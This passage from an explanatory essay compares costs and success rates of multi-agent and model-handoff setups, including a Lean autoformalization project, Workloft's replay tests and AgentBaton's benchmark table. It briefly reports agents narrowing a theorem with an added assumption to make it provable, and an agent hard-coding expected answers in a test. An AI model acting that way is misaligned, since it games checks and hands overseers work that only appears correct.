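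### A project with an almost perfect check

In a much larger job, described in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) had a team of agents translate a theorem about quantum states into Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. An orchestrator assigned tasks to specialised sub-agents and combined their results. The library came to about 227,000 lines, and the recorded bill was $20,206, mostly for orchestration and writing proofs.

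Lean accepts only valid proofs, so it is close to the perfect check in the break-even rule. But it can't detect that an agent has proved the wrong theorem, so checking each worker's result doesn't protect against a mistake in what the coordinator asked for. Early in the project, the agents added an assumption that made the theorem easier to prove but much narrower, and they built many later results on it, all with valid proofs. Removing it meant reorganising many earlier arguments. The physicists reviewed a readable outline of the work six times to catch such errors.

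The project had no second run with a single agent or a different mix of models, so it can't show whether delegation saved money.

### Two replays of past jobs

Workloft, which runs its own fleet of agents, published two tests in November 2026 of switching models partway through a job, neither of which ran a model. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *The handoff that saved 3%, not 30%*, took the logs of 20 jobs that had cost $109 on Claude Opus 4.8 and calculated what the jobs would have cost if a cheaper model had taken over once the planning seemed finished. A safety rule would have returned the job to Opus whenever the agent opened a new file, started another subtask, hit an error or reasoned at length.

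The saving was 2.5% to 3.6% with the safety rule, but would have been 43% with Sonnet 5 and 62% with Haiku 4.5 without it. The rule removed most of the saving because 38% of the steps after the switch counted as hard, and every job had a hard step well after the switch. Workloft decided not to adopt the scheme.

Its definition of a hard step may be too broad. Of the 334 hard steps, 178 consisted of finding new files, which Osmani and Khalil would readily leave to a cheap model. The low saving is therefore partly a result of how broadly hard steps were defined.

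Five days later, Alfred and Bob (2026) described the reverse arrangement in *Cheap-to-Opus handoff*. A job starts on a cheap model and moves permanently to Opus if the log shows signs of trouble, such as repeated failures, repeated calls to the same tool, or unusually slow steps. They reported that this cut the cost of jobs with connected steps by 93%, from $41.09 to $2.74, without lowering the success rate.

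That saving follows directly from Workloft's assumption that Opus costs 15 times as much as the cheap model. The detector found no trouble in these jobs, so the calculation repriced every step at the cheap model's rate, and $41.09 divided by 15 is $2.74. On batches of unrelated items, such as scoring a series of papers, the reported success rate fell by 63 to 77 points, because trouble with one item doesn't predict trouble with the next. Workloft excludes such batches, and for now the detector only records what it would have done.

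A replay can't show what the cheap model would have done, because each step of an agent's run depends on the ones before. For example, Opus might find the date function at step 12 by searching for "payment terms", while Haiku might search for "due date", open the wrong file and write a fix there. The rest of Opus's log would then not apply to Haiku's run, so it couldn't show whether Haiku would have succeeded, how many steps it would have taken or whether it would have shown signs of trouble. In Khalil's test, the team with a cheap explorer took almost twice as many steps as Opus. And an agent that writes the expected answer into the code, as in Mane's test, might trigger none of Workloft's alarms.

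Alfred and Bob credit the cheap-first idea to *AgentBaton*, but that paper recommends the opposite. Li, Jiang and colleagues replayed a recorded run only to restore the files as they stood at a chosen point. A second model then took over and did the remaining work for real. These are results for DeepSWE, counting Qwen3.8-27B as free:

| Strong model | Alone | Qwen starts, strong model takes over at 30% | Strong model starts, Qwen takes over |
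|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 61.1%, $3.16 | 62.8%, $2.93 | 58.4%, $0.49 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.5%, $4.73 | 62.0%, $4.45 | 72.6%, $1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1%, $5.32 | 70.8%, $5.00 | 60.2%, $1.02 |

Starting with Qwen saved only 6% to 7%. When the strong model took over later, at 75% of Qwen's run, the runs with GLM and Kimi cost much less, but their solve rates were 8 and 23 points lower than when those models worked alone. The runs with Sol cost more than Sol alone. These switches came at fixed points in the run, so a rule that switches in response to trouble might do better, but Workloft's replay provides no evidence that it would.

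In the last column, a small trained model decides when to switch from the expensive model to the cheap one. It checks for a working draft, feedback from running it, and remaining work that is mostly local repair or testing. Across 11 pairs of models and two benchmarks, this method reduced charges by 65.9% on average, but accuracy fell by at least 5% of its original value in 10 of the 22 comparisons. The savings didn't depend on counting the cheap model as free. When Claude Opus 5 handed over to the paid GPT-5.6 Luna, the cost per DeepSWE task fell from $9.91 to $2.92, and the share solved rose from 67.3% to 76.1%.

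Unlike Workloft's rule, this one never returns the job to the strong model, so the cheap model had to handle whatever came up late in the run. It often succeeded, which suggests that Workloft's safety rule reduced savings unnecessarily. But Workloft's jobs also included research and used older models, so only a live test could confirm this.

Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* describes a less drastic form of cheap-first work, an experimental feature in which the main model stays in charge but consults a stronger one before committing to an approach, when an error keeps recurring, or before declaring the task complete. The advisor reads the whole conversation, which costs 80 cents per 100,000 tokens at Fable's price for new input. A consultation at the end can catch an error that the cheaper model hasn't noticed, but one in the middle depends on the cheaper model recognising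 that it is stuck.
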